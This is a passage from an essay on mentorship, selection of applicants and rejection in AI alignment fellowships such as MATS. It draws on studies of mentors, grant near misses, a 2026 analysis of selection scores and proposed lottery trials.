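A companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the quality of the department made no difference to professors' output, although it mattered a great deal to doctoral students. Professors' output depended instead on the quality of their co-authors, who could be anywhere. Young researchers don't yet have a network of co-authors, so they depend on colleagues in their department. The same is probably true of newcomers to alignment, and less true of a professor who moves into the field with thirty collaborators.

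### Mentors who later won prizes

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) compared mentors who would have looked the same to a student choosing between them. They followed 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched each mentor who would later win a scientific prize with others on 11 traits, such as field, publications, citations, number of students and university rank. The match covered the mentors' careers up to the year of the prize. They counted students as the winner's only if they had graduated before the prize.

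Students of future winners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. After the team adjusted for the students' own citations, their co-authors and several other factors, the ratios fell to 2.1 and 1.4. The lower figures could understate a mentor's effect, since a good mentor presumably helps students write papers that people cite, and the adjustment excludes that help.

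The comparison is fair only if the two groups of students were equally good, and matching mentors does not guarantee that. Better students may have chosen the future prizewinners because they could tell which professors had the better ideas long before a prize committee did. Ma and colleagues report two findings that suggest otherwise. The two groups got first jobs at universities of similar rank, and for about ten years after graduating, the future winners' students averaged fewer citations a year than the others (28 against 37). They overtook the others only later, which is not what one would expect if their mentors had taken the most obviously talented students.

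However, prizes are an imperfect measure of success, because prizewinners are well placed to recommend others and may remember a former student decades later. The ratios were much the same for students who had graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize, but these students could still benefit from their mentor's fame after the prize. I expect that some of the doubling came from this.

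Of these designs, the expulsions come closest to ruling out the possibility that good students chose good mentors, because a government decided who left. Turnover among physicists has a similar advantage, provided that professors did not come and go for reasons connected with their students. Comparing universities avoids the problem of students choosing their advisers, but students still chose which university to attend. Matching can account only for differences between students that appear in the records.

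### What a mentor passes on

Technique is the part of mentoring that newcomers can most easily get elsewhere. Angrist and Diederichs found that economics students who wrote papers with their advisers did no better than those who didn't, and Ma and colleagues found that scientists who wrote a larger share of their papers with their mentor were less likely to win prizes. These findings suggest that working side by side with a mentor is not what makes a researcher, though co-authorship is a crude measure of teaching, since weaker students may need more help. The neuroscience trial that put students in a shared laboratory under a few instructors supports the same conclusion. One MATS fellow credited a mentor's collaborator, rather than the mentor, with teaching them a great deal of machine-learning engineering in a short time.

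Judgement about problems is easier to learn from a good researcher than from anyone else. Ma and colleagues think their results arose because mentors passed on tacit knowledge, which is what scientists find hard to write down, such as how to choose a problem, frame a question, answer a reviewer or present a finding. Their evidence is indirect, because the study did not measure such knowledge. Students did best when they worked on topics different from their mentor's, so they were not simply inheriting a fashionable subject. That pattern would fit students learning a general skill in choosing and presenting problems.

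Angrist and Diederichs found that economics graduates whose thesis cited an adviser's work published 16% more in the six years after their degree than those whose thesis did not. This seems to conflict with the finding by Ma's team, which followed whole careers, that people did better when they moved away from their mentor's subject. Both could be true if people do well to start near that subject and move away later. A citation may also just mean that the student had found an adviser who understood the topic. For a fellow with ten weeks, starting close to the mentor's work seems safer, if only because the mentor will spot mistakes sooner.

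The timing of mentorship may matter too. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (2018), Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues studied 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained as both doctoral students and postdocs. Their postdoctoral mentors mattered more to their later success than their doctoral mentors did. The reason may be that people can absorb judgement only once they have the technique. But postdoctoral mentors also choose among people who have already shown what they can do, so selection probably explains part of the difference.

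Judgement takes more than ten weeks to acquire. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS fellows rated what the programme calls their "research taste" 1.35 points higher out of ten at the end than at the beginning, and their breadth of knowledge 1.93 points higher. These are self-ratings and the difference between the two gains is small, but BlueDot noticed the same pattern in its courses.

Mentors also influence what kind of career people want. The best test is a randomised trial outside science. In *Social Influence in Career Choice*, Eesley and Wang studied an entrepreneurship class in which students were randomly assigned a mentor who either was or was not an entrepreneur. Students with an entrepreneur as their mentor were more likely to take up an entrepreneurial career, particularly by joining a young company. Every student had a mentor, so the difference came from who the mentor was. The effect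 was greatest for students whose parents were not entrepreneurs. The L'Oréal scientists who visited French schools probably influenced students in a similar way.

In *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017) start from the observation that people usually choose associates for the few qualities that matter most to the relationship. A young biologist might pick a laboratory for its science and then discover that its head also files patents and founds companies. If she later starts a company herself, his example is a more plausible cause than her original plans, because she didn't choose him for his business activities. They call this effect a career imprint and use the idea to study how academics become entrepreneurs.

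If most of an alignment programme's mentors work at AI companies, its fellows may come to see a company job as the normal next step, even though they applied because of their mentor's papers. A programme that wants more people to found organisations or stay in universities should probably recruit some mentors who have done so.

Introductions seem to depend more on being there in person than on the mentor. The median fellow in that winter's programme finished it knowing five more professionals to ask for career advice and five more possible collaborators. Remote fellows gained fewer, although they had mentors too, so many of the contacts must have come through dinners, the shared office and other fellows. Fellows who already had connections in the field credited more of the programme's value to their mentor, presumably because they needed the introductions less.

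The value of a reference depends on who signs it. In the study of prizewinners, future winners and the mentors they were matched with had equal reputations before the prize, so their letters should have carried equal weight, and their students got similar first jobs. The advantage of having trained with a future winner took a decade to appear. A strong letter may help a student get a first job, but it can't account for that later difference.

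### When mentoring goes badly

Evidence on harmful mentorship is much thinner than evidence on successful mentorship, partly because databases of scientists leave out people who gave up. Problems with a supervisor often contribute to a decision to abandon a doctorate, according to Elephant in the Lab's *when relationships between supervisors and doctoral researchers go wrong*, which describes the supervisor as "the central and most powerful person" for a doctoral student. Family, money or a department's culture may also play a part, so it is hard to say how many students who left would have stayed with a different supervisor.

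One comparison suggests that supervisors can be active in research without neglecting their students. Waldinger cites work by van Ours and Ridder on economics students at three Dutch universities. Students whose supervisors were more active researchers dropped out less and finished more often, though able students may have chosen those supervisors and been more likely to finish anyway.

Fellows at MATS rated their mentors 8.1 out of 10 on average in the winter of 2023–24. The most common complaint was that mentors were not available enough. One fellow, whose mentor worked remotely, described meetings of 20 to 30 minutes a week towards the end and almost no help between them. Another said that one of their two mentors wanted code and did not want to discuss its purpose. By contrast, one mentor read a fellow's updates every day and sent new ideas several times a week. The median mentor spent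 two hours a week communicating with each fellow, but the mean was three, so a few spent far more.

Fellows have less time than doctoral students to recover from a setback, since losing a month means losing nearly half of the programme. They also hesitate to complain because their mentor's endorsement helps decide who gets an extension. In 2023, MATS let some fellows switch to a more suitable mentor. It also employs a community manager with whom fellows can discuss conflicts or poor mental health, and it tries to keep those conversations from the people who evaluate them. Most fellows met the manager only once, but some who never needed help said they were glad it was available.

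### Research managers

Many problems in a short project need attention more than expertise. MATS used to offer optional coaching on planning and productivity, which it kept confidential from mentors. In the autumn of 2023 it tried having a research manager meet weekly with each fellow of one mentor, Ethan Perez, and it extended this to most of the programme that winter. The manager asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, whether the fellow needed more computing power and whether they had feedback for the mentor, then sent the mentor a short report.

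The arrangement splits the job between a senior scientist, who sets the direction, judges the results and supplies technical knowledge, and a manager, who handles plans, deadlines, conflicts between teammates and grant paperwork. If a fellow loses four days to a broken cloud-computing account and is too embarrassed to tell a famous researcher, the manager can hear about it and get it fixed before the fellow's next meeting with the mentor. The fellow and mentor can then spend that hour discussing whether the experiment means anything. One mentor learned from a manager that his fellows preferred individual meetings to group ones, and changed his meetings.

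Both sides said they got about 10% more done because of the managers, taking the median answer. Other answers from the same survey make that figure look generous:

| Median answer, winter 2023–24 | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work accomplished | 10% | 10% |
| Productive hours gained over ten weeks | 10 | 4 |
| Grant they would value equally | $1,000 | $3,000 |

Ten extra hours are only 2.5% of a fellow's roughly 400. The managers may have made the other 390 hours more useful, for instance by steering fellows away from dead ends, or respondents may have answered with a round number. The grant values totaled about $184,000 across all respondents. That would pay for six managers if each costs $30,000 for the ten weeks, although respondents weren't spending real money.

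The mentors' answers about doing the work themselves are more convincing. All who answered thought they could have done some of what the managers did, but 57% said they probably would not have found the time. Only 7% of fellows expected their mentor would have stepped in and done it better. However, an experienced researcher working alone saw little use in the meetings, and 40% of mentors with a manager wished the manager knew more about research.

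The change made managers more useful to mentors, but also riskier for fellows to confide in. Under the old system, a fellow could admit to being lost without the mentor hearing of it. Under the new one, the manager writes to the mentor every week. When MATS planned the change, it said managers would share information only with the fellow's consent, which helps if fellows feel free to refuse.

The mentors were fairly satisfied. They rated their likelihood of recommending MATS to other researchers at 8.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.2 for the fellows. Their most common reasons for valuing the program were helping new researchers, gaining practice as a mentor, and advancing AI safety and their own projects. On average, they estimated that their mentoring had improved by 18%. That figure is hard to interpret, but if mentors do improve with practice, a fellowship trains supervisors as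 well as fellows.

### How MATS chooses its mentors

Mentors choose their own fellows, so the choice of mentors largely determines what research a programme produces. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor at MATS. They asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to have room for 80. To help choose mentors, MATS listed about 100 possible advisers and invited 30, of whom 12 took part. These advisers came from non-profits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and funders. They scored the mentor applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in their own areas of research, and the median applicant received four scores.

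An average score of 7 or more was generally enough for a place. MATS also took some applicants with scores between 5 and 7 to keep the range of research wide. It used ratings from research managers and former fellows to help decide how many fellows each returning mentor could have. In total, 38 mentors took 77 fellows. Of the 24 applicants who worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, 7 got in. Of the 18 in oversight and control, which is about supervising AI systems and limiting the harm they can do, 11 got in. For the summer of 2025, the number of applicants rose to 115.

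This process tests research more thoroughly than mentoring. First-time mentors have no ratings from fellows, so the advisers must judge them by their research and whatever else they know about them. The economists' results give some support for relying on research, since an adviser's own research was the only trait that clearly held up when they compared whole universities. But the economists counted published articles, while the advisers' scores reflect opinions about which lines of alignment research will matter, and researchers disagree a good deal about that.

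One reader of the announcement commented that statistics about unnamed advisers gave outsiders little reason to trust them. MATS first replied that anonymity encouraged honest reviews, then published the names of ten of the twelve advisers. Several had been MATS mentors. Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest and could not score their own applications, but in a small field they could hardly avoid scoring people they knew.

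### How far a mentor's time will stretch

A programme that turns away so many willing mentors could accept more of them or give the best ones more fellows. MATS has moved towards larger groups. In the summer of 2024, the median fellow shared a mentor with one other fellow, and by the following winter the median fellow shared one with two others.

In economics, the busiest 10% of advisers at the eight universities handled about half of all the advising, and Angrist and Diederichs found no sign that this hurt their students. Larger year groups also produced proportionately more research, with 1.3 to 1.5 extra articles for each extra student. In the sciences, however, Ma and colleagues found that students were less successful if their mentor had many other students or if they were among the mentor's later students. An economist can advise a largely independent thesis in occasional meetings,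 but many alignment projects probably need closer attention from someone, even if not the adviser.

Managers don't seem to free enough of mentors' time for them to take on more fellows. The median mentor gained four hours over ten weeks, or 24 minutes a week, while each fellow took about two hours a week. Nearly all mentors (95%) said that another fellow would have taken time from their own research. So the case for managers is that fellows get more out of the mentor's two hours, and a programme that hired managers to double its intake would probably fall short.

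Even so, other people can do much of a mentor's work. Peers and engineers can teach the tools, and a fellow stuck on a bug late at night will get help faster from someone sitting nearby than from a mentor. Managers can keep a project on schedule and notice when someone is miserable. The programme can provide most of the introductions by putting people in one building and inviting guests. Any of them can offer encouragement, though the entrepreneurship trial suggests that it helps to know someone who does the job.

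It still takes someone with a good track record to judge whether a problem is worth three months or whether a surprising result is real. A programme with few mentors should reserve their time for these judgements first, for example by having them read a two-page plan before the project starts, when changing direction is easy. Mentors also have to see enough of a fellow's thinking to vouch for it. An employer will learn little from a famous mentor's letter if the mentor knows the fellow only from a manager's weekly reports.

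## Selecting applicants, and what happens to those turned away

Most people who want a mentor in alignment don't get one. MATS accepted about a third of its applicants in the summer of 2022, but made offers to only 6% for the summer of 2026. Pivotal Research, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, typically accepts about 3%. Programmes this selective need to know whether they are choosing the right people. What happens to rejected applicants also matters, because they far outnumber the fellows and have already shown that they want to do the work.

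### How MATS chose its fellows in summer 2026

*MATS fellow selection* (2026) is an unsigned analysis, dated 10 May 2026, of five rounds of applications to MATS. Whoever produced it had access to MATS's internal records, including mentors' ratings of fellows, but MATS does not appear to have commented on it publicly. The technical notes mention CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI probably did much of the work. The text contradicts the tables in several places, and the tables are probably more reliable.

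One part, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, counts the applicants for summer 2026. A stream is one or more mentors with a shared research agenda.

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached mentors' review | 804 | 40% |
| At least one stream showed interest | 519 | 65% |
| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 36% |
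| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

The other 63 people whom streams ranked went on a waiting list.

Applicants began by describing their background and motivation and choosing broad areas of research. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short. Language models then graded the remaining applications against written criteria, and for most applicants the score decided whether any mentor would read their application. Those who got through applied to particular streams, which could interview them or set them a test. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, applicants may not use language models to write any part of an application unless a test allows it.

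The score mattered most, because it eliminated 1,187 people. For the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models and attracted 1,683 applicants, the formula was:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

technical skills = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance was 1 for research directly related to the streams a person wanted, 0.85 for neighbouring work and 0.60 for distant work. The final score ran from 0 to 4.

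A physicist might get the top mark of 4 for research and for mathematics, 3 for soft skills, 2 for software and 1 for machine-learning engineering. Her overall score would be 2.3 if the grader rates physics as distant from alignment, and 2.8 if it rates physics as a neighbouring field. The average among applicants who reached mentors' review was 2.5, so the grader's judgement of her subject could decide whether a mentor sees her application.

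MATS chose the weights in its composite score by judgement. *Are the composite weights right?* calculated which weights would have best predicted which applicants mentors ranked. These were 57% for research skills instead of 50%, 23% for mathematics instead of 7%, and zero for machine-learning engineering. The new weights predicted mentors' choices only slightly better than the old ones, and the improvement could be due to chance. They also reflect mentors' preferences, which may differ from what makes a good researcher.

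### How well an application predicts success

One way to check the score is to compare an applicant whom mentors ranked with one they did not, and see who scored higher. If the score were useless, the ranked applicant would score higher half the time. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* puts the figure at 82% for everyone on the empirical track, but only 68% among people who had reached mentors' review. The 82% is too high because low scorers seldom had the chance to impress a mentor. The 68% is probably too low because of restriction of range, which means that a trait predicts less among people already selected for it than it would in the whole pool.

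This can be misleading. For example, suppose ten people apply to a programme and take a coding test, and we know how good each person's research would be if they were admitted (10 is best).

| Coding score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of research | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 9 |

Across all ten applicants, the correlation between coding and research scores is 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The programme admits the four with the highest coding scores, and among them the correlation is exactly 0. These four fellows average 8.5 for research, while four applicants drawn at random would average about 5.5. But a director who looked only at the fellows would conclude that the coding test was worthless and might drop it.

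MATS may be in this position. In the three rounds before summer 2026, applicants took CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that when a successful applicant was compared with an unsuccessful one, the successful applicant had the higher score 70 to 78% of the time. Among the fellows, however, test scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. The analyst called this a paradox and recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

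Restriction of range makes that advice less secure than it looks, and so does the related problem of admitting people on a mix of strengths. A poor coder usually needed some other strength to get in, such as an excellent research record, while a brilliant coder could get in with a weaker one. Among fellows, the worse coders will therefore tend to be the better researchers, which lowers the correlation and can even make it negative. The results show that the test doesn't help in choosing between people who would all get in anyway, but not how badly the weakest coders in the whole pool would have done.

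The same caution applies to a comparison with an outside test. In *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, 87 applicants completed a five-hour research-engineering task for a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI ran together. The correlation between MATS's score and performance on the task was 0.05, though with so few people the true figure could be as high as about 0.26. The analyst acknowledged that all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection.

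### Predicting mentors' ratings

*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* also reports regressions that predict mentors' ratings from all the application data together, for the seventh to ninth rounds. The inputs were the coding score, education and background experience, and, in the later two rounds, reviewers' marks for research independence, publications, technical ability and motivation. The share of variation explained ranges from 0%, if the application data don't help predict the rating, to 100%, if they predict it exactly. The results are below, with a standard correction for chance in the last column.

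| Round | Fellows | Variation explained | After correcting for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 8% | about 2% |
| Eighth | 67 | 34% | about 26% |
| Ninth | 55 | 26% | about 15% |

The correction is needed because a formula fitted to a few dozen people always picks up some coincidences. With 67 people, seven useless inputs would on average explain about 11% of the variation by chance. The corrected figures assume the fewest inputs that fit the analyst's description, so they may still be slightly high.

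According to the analysis's summary, applications explain "at most ~25%" of the variation, but two of the three figures beside that claim are higher. After the correction, the summary is nearly right, apparently by accident. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, another page of the analysis, gives different numbers of fellows for the same calculation (37, 58 and 55), which is a further reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

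Even 26% would be useful, because it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. That is enough to choose applicants considerably better than at random, but not to predict which of two strong candidates will do better. Because of restriction of range, applications might also predict more if the programme admitted a wider mix of people. The most consistent predictor was a record of publications, which was also associated with publishing after the programme.

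Mentors' ratings are a doubtful measure of research. Mentors rated fellows on technical skill, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. In *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounted for 60 to 69% of the variation in the four ratings, compared with about 25% if the ratings had been unrelated. The analyst attributed this to the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone affects every specific judgement about them. For example, a mentor who enjoys working with a fellow may give her a higher rating for knowledge he has never tested.

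Alternatively, good researchers may tend to be good at all four things. To tell these explanations apart, MATS could give the fellow's final report to a second researcher who has never met her. If the second researcher's marks for technical skill agreed with the mentor's, the mentor was probably judging the work. Mentors also chose the fellows they later rated, so giving a low mark partly means admitting that they chose badly.

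For the same reason, ratings are a poor way to judge whether MATS has become better at choosing fellows. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average ratings of 7.2, 7.3, 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten for four successive rounds, but mentors may now expect more than they used to. The programme's staff think that fellows' technical ability has risen, while one critic thinks the typical fellow now understands less about why AI might be dangerous. Both could be right, and a single average can't show whether fellows have improved in one respect and declined in the other.

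### Where the score went wrong

The analyst recommended a minimum score that would exclude the bottom 30 to 40% of people who reached mentors' review on the empirical track, arguing that almost none of them had a chance. The table in *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* contradicts this. Streams ranked 19% of applicants in the lowest tenth by score, 30% of those in the third-lowest tenth, and only 2% of those in the fourth-lowest. Working back from these percentages, about 33 of the 130 ranked applicants in the table came from the bottom 40%, so the proposed minimum would have excluded about a quarter of the people mentors wanted.

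*Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes what happened to applicants who advanced by routes other than the score. MATS let through 14 applicants who had missed the cutoff but were in the top 10% on the coding test. Streams ranked five of them (36%), compared with 19% of everyone on the empirical track at that stage. With only 14 people, the difference could easily be luck, but it gives little reason to think the coding test is worthless.

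Neel Nanda runs his own selection process alongside MATS's, and 23 of his trainees were also in the regular pool. Fourteen of them scored too low to pass. Eight of those 14 were still ranked, about the same proportion as among the nine who passed. Nanda may have ranked some of them himself, so they didn't necessarily impress someone who didn't already know them. But a mentor who has watched someone work knows things that aren't on any application form, which may be why references from AI safety organisations were also unusually good predictors of selection. Relying more on references would help applicants who already have contacts in the field, at the expense of those who don't.

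Applying takes a lot of time. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is an account by an applicant accepted for autumn 2026, who spent 35 to 40 hours on the process, mostly writing answers for nine streams. Eight streams rejected the applicant, and the ninth, OpenAI's safety team, made an offer. The results differed partly because streams want different things. For instance, interpretability mentors gave most weight to research and mathematics, while those working on control preferred software engineers. But the results also suggest that a successful applicant can come close to getting no offers.

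If 800 people each spent 20 hours applying, they would spend 16,000 hours in total, as much as 40 fellows work in ten weeks. Pivotal has shortened its main form so that most people need less than an hour, with another 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. Even long applications only partly predict what mentors later think of fellows, so other programmes could probably shorten theirs too.

### After a near miss

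The best evidence on people who narrowly fail comes from research grants. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) studied junior scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for a major NIH grant, worth $1.3 million over five years on average. They compared 623 applicants who fell just short of the cutoff score with 561 who just cleared it. Before the decision, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 characteristics, including past publications and citations.

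Failing drove some scientists out. A year later, the share still active in the NIH system was 11 percentage points lower among the near misses than among the narrow winners. Wang and colleagues estimate that a near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the system over the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points. (Some of these people may have carried on with other funding or in industry.)

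The near misses who remained published as many papers as the narrow winners, and 16.1% of their papers in the first five years were among the most-cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for the winners. Their papers also attracted more citations over the following five years, even though they had started with less money.

The setback may have raised the near misses' average by driving out weaker scientists. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed narrow winners from the comparison until both groups had lost the same proportion of people. They removed the winners with the most papers and the fewest hits, which raised the hit rate of those who remained. The near misses still did better, though by a smaller margin. Wang and colleagues conclude that failure itself probably improved some people's work, perhaps by making them try harder, but they could not find the mechanism. Changes of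 topic, collaborators or university did not explain the improvement.

That conclusion is less certain than the finding about people leaving. Many of the tests treat each paper as independent evidence, but papers by the same scientist resemble each other, so the results look more precise than they are. The analysis that used the cutoff itself found an advantage that was barely statistically significant. Wang and colleagues also warn against deliberately putting obstacles in young scientists' way, since only those who stay can benefit.

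Suppose 80 of every 100 narrow winners and 68 of every 100 near misses stay active, and each publishes ten papers. At the rates above, the winners would produce 106 highly cited papers and the near misses 109. The success of the near misses who stayed would roughly make up for the highly cited papers lost when others left, but 12 more near misses than winners would have had their careers cut short.

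Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in a 2018 study of a Dutch early-career grant, the Veni. Narrow winners received more than twice as much funding as near misses over the next eight years. *Inequality in science funding* (2018) quotes Bol as saying that, by the start of 2018, narrow winners from the 2000 to 2008 rounds were 50% more likely to be professors. Part of the reason is that people who lost were less likely to apply for other grants, according to The Scientist's *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* adds that winners had more resources to spend on further applications.

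The two results are compatible because they concern different people and different kinds of success. The Dutch team measured funding and posts, and someone who stops applying gets neither. Wang's team measured the quality of papers by people who kept going. The near misses in that study caught up in NIH funding after five years, but the comparison included only scientists who had stayed in the system. Both teams found that narrowly missing a grant makes people less likely to try again. The Dutch applicants may also have had more to lose, because a first grant can decide whether someone gets a permanent job.

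A newer British study supports the idea that early grants bring more money but not necessarily better work. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, followed 814 finalists in Medical Research Council competitions held between 2006 and 2016. They weighted the winners and unsuccessful finalists to be alike on age, publications, earlier funding and other traits. Winners later received much more research income, but overall they did not publish more or attract more citations.

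Women who won were cited more than women who lost, while men showed no such gain. The difference between the sexes is of borderline statistical significance. The study left out 45 people who lost this competition but won a similar award elsewhere. This makes the comparison between funding and no funding cleaner, but it also removes some of the most successful applicants among those turned away.

Alignment programmes probably have more reason to worry about people leaving than about the quality of those who stay. NIH applicants have spent many years training as biomedical scientists and have few other uses for that training, whereas a software engineer whom MATS rejects can go straight back to software work. NIH applicants also receive a score and reviewers' comments, so they know how close they came and what to fix. If people learn anything from failure, this feedback is probably part of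 the reason, and many fellowship applicants never get it.

### Second attempts and rejection letters

About a quarter of the applicants to MATS for summer 2026 had applied before. Streams ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* attributes most of this advantage to passing the earlier stages. But among people on the empirical track who reached mentors' review, streams still ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of the others. The two groups had almost the same average scores (2.51 and 2.44), so mentors evidently saw something in returning applicants that the scores didn't capture.

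This doesn't mean that reapplying more than doubles anyone's chances, because people who came close the first time, or who have since published something, are more likely to come back. MATS asked only whether people had applied before, not when or how far they got. Linking applications across rounds would show whether a person's score rises on a second attempt, and how many strong candidates never return.

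A rejection letter is the easiest way to influence that decision. Applicants shared letters from about 20 organisations in 2026, some only a few sentences long. Nearly all the organisations invited people to apply again, and almost half recommended BlueDot. Such general advice is fine for a beginner but discourages someone who finished BlueDot's courses two years ago and has just been rejected in the final round.

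Several programmes already do better. ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter, including versions for overqualified applicants, whom it invites to teach, and for applicants who suit a different kind of programme. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, tells applicants what successful candidates had done. MATS sends different letters at different stages, and at least one person who reached the last stage received detailed comments, partly written by a language model, on their work test.

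Proposals in 2026 went further. They started from the fact that programmes reject people for different reasons, so the letters should differ too:

- A near miss should hear that she came close, and when the next round opens.
- Someone who needs more skill should get a specific course or project at the right level.
- Someone who applied to the wrong kind of programme should learn which kind would suit him.
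- Someone who is unlikely ever to succeed should not get false encouragement, although this letter is the hardest to write.

Other suggestions were a standard letter that any programme could adapt, direct referrals of near misses to other fellowships, a shared database of applicants and an event for the strongest rejected applicants. Referrals would save the most work if programmes trusted each other's judgement, but it isn't clear that they do, and other fellowships are full too. A shared database raises privacy concerns. It could also let one programme's low rating of an applicant influence reviewers elsewhere who might otherwise have judged her differently.

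Telling narrowly rejected applicants that they came close seems the most promising change, and it costs almost nothing. Bol similarly suggested that Dutch funders contact people who narrowly missed a grant and encourage them to apply again. Nobody has tested whether it works. A programme that praises too many people would raise hopes it can't meet and persuade some of them to spend another 40 hours applying with a small chance of success.

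### Drawing lots for the last places

Reviewers may be able to identify clear successes and clear failures, but the MATS analyst describes fine distinctions among the strongest applicants as largely guesswork. A programme could therefore fill its last places by lottery and compare the later careers of the applicants who won and lost to learn what the fellowship achieves.

The main difficulty is numbers. Suppose n people win the draw, n lose it, and the programme later checks what share of each group is still in alignment research. Call the average of the two shares p and the difference between them d. Chance alone would make the observed difference vary with a standard error of about √(2p(1−p)/n). For an 80% probability of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, d needs to be about 2.8 times as large as that standard error. Rearranging gives a simple rule:

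n per group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

If half of the losers stay in the field, the rule gives these sizes:

| Share of winners who stay | Difference | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 points | 96 |
| 60% | 10 points | 396 |
| 55% | 5 points | about 1,600 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, so one round of a fellowship is too small to detect a modest benefit. If MATS had admitted 60 of the 189 people its streams ranked in summer 2026 outright and drawn lots among the other 129, about 66 would have won a place and 63 would have lost. Comparing those two groups could reliably detect only a difference of about 24 percentage points. Two such rounds would be enough to detect a 20-point difference, and six a 10-point one. MATS now runs three fellowships a year, so six rounds would take two years, plus the time needed to see who stays.

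Real trials need more people, because some applicants who lose the draw will find other fellowships. If 30% of the applicants who lost joined an equally good fellowship elsewhere, a true effect of 20 points would be measured as 14, and the number needed in each group would double to about 190. Programmes should still count everyone in the group they were drawn into. Dropping losers who found another fellowship, or winners who declined their place, would bring back the selection effect that the lottery was meant to remove.

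Mentors may reasonably object to a stranger choosing whom they work with for ten weeks, so the draw could take place within each stream instead. A mentor would name two people she would be equally happy to supervise, and the programme would toss a coin. Mentors who prefer one candidate could decline to take part. The trial would then include only close calls, as intended, but finding enough of them would take longer.

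A lottery ignores any differences mentors can still detect among borderline applicants, but the loss is likely to be small. If mentors' choices would have raised the share of these 66 fellows who stay in the field by two percentage points, the field would lose about one researcher per round by using a lottery. But funders would learn whether the programme was having much effect on the other 65. The loss would be much larger if a programme drew lots among all its applicants, which hardly anyone would recommend on this evidence.

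A lottery doesn't change the number of places, and for borderline applicants the outcome already depends on which reviewer read the form. Using a lottery is more honest about the role of chance, provided that applicants know about the draw before they apply and agree to let the programme follow their careers. Some will still find it unfair that their future depends on a draw. Losing a draw might hurt less than being rejected on merit, or it might hurt more, so a programme that runs a lottery should ask the applicants it turns away.

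A more serious problem is that rejection may itself drive people away, as it did at the NIH. The difference between admitted and rejected applicants would then include that harm as well as any benefit from the fellowship. Suppose 60% of borderline candidates would stay in the field if the fellowship did not exist, but admission raises this to 70% and rejection lowers it to 50%. The trial would show a difference of 20 points, though the training added only 10. Kind and useful rejection letters would reduce this distortion. Guaranteeing rejected applicants a place in the next round would remove most of the discouragement, but it would also end the comparison after a few months.

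Even a clear result from a trial might not hold for a programme's strongest fellows. Staying in the field is also a crude measure of success, so a trial should record what people work on and publish as well as whether they have a job.

Rejection letters would be much easier to test than fellowships because there are so many more of them. In summer 2026, 615 people reached mentors' review at MATS but were not ranked by any stream, and about 1,200 more were rejected at the previous stage. Suppose 30% of them would normally apply again, and a better letter might raise that to 40%. By the same rule, a test would need about 364 people in each group. MATS could reach that number in a single round by sending the new letter to a random half of those it rejected. Within a year, it would know how many had reapplied and whether their second applications were any stronger.

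## Jobs and supervisors

Fellows need jobs after a programme ends, however well it selects them. If employers can take 400 newcomers a year, training 2,000 people instead of 1,000 mostly changes who gets the jobs. For decades, universities have trained more researchers than they can hire, and people who study universities have found fairly simple ways to estimate how many a field can employ.

### How many doctorates one professor produces

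Ghaffarzadegan, Xue and Larson (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, treat professors as a population that reproduces. Professors train doctoral students, some of whom become professors and train students of their own. The academic reproduction number, R0, is the number of doctoral graduates one professor produces in a career. It averages 7.8 in American engineering.

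A professor who retires leaves one vacancy. If the number of posts stays constant, only one of the 7.8 graduates can fill it:

share who can become professors = 1 / R0 = 1 / 7.8 ≈ 12.8%

Better training would improve the candidates but not the share that universities hire. Even if every professor became an excellent mentor, universities would still turn down seven out of eight.

Competition for faculty jobs varies a great deal between branches of engineering. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* gives the average number of graduates per tenure-track position for 2006 to 2021. The averages range from 2.5 in architectural engineering, where about 40% of graduates could become professors, to 17.3 in environmental engineering, where about 6% could. For engineering as a whole, the number of graduates per position rose until 2015 and then levelled off.

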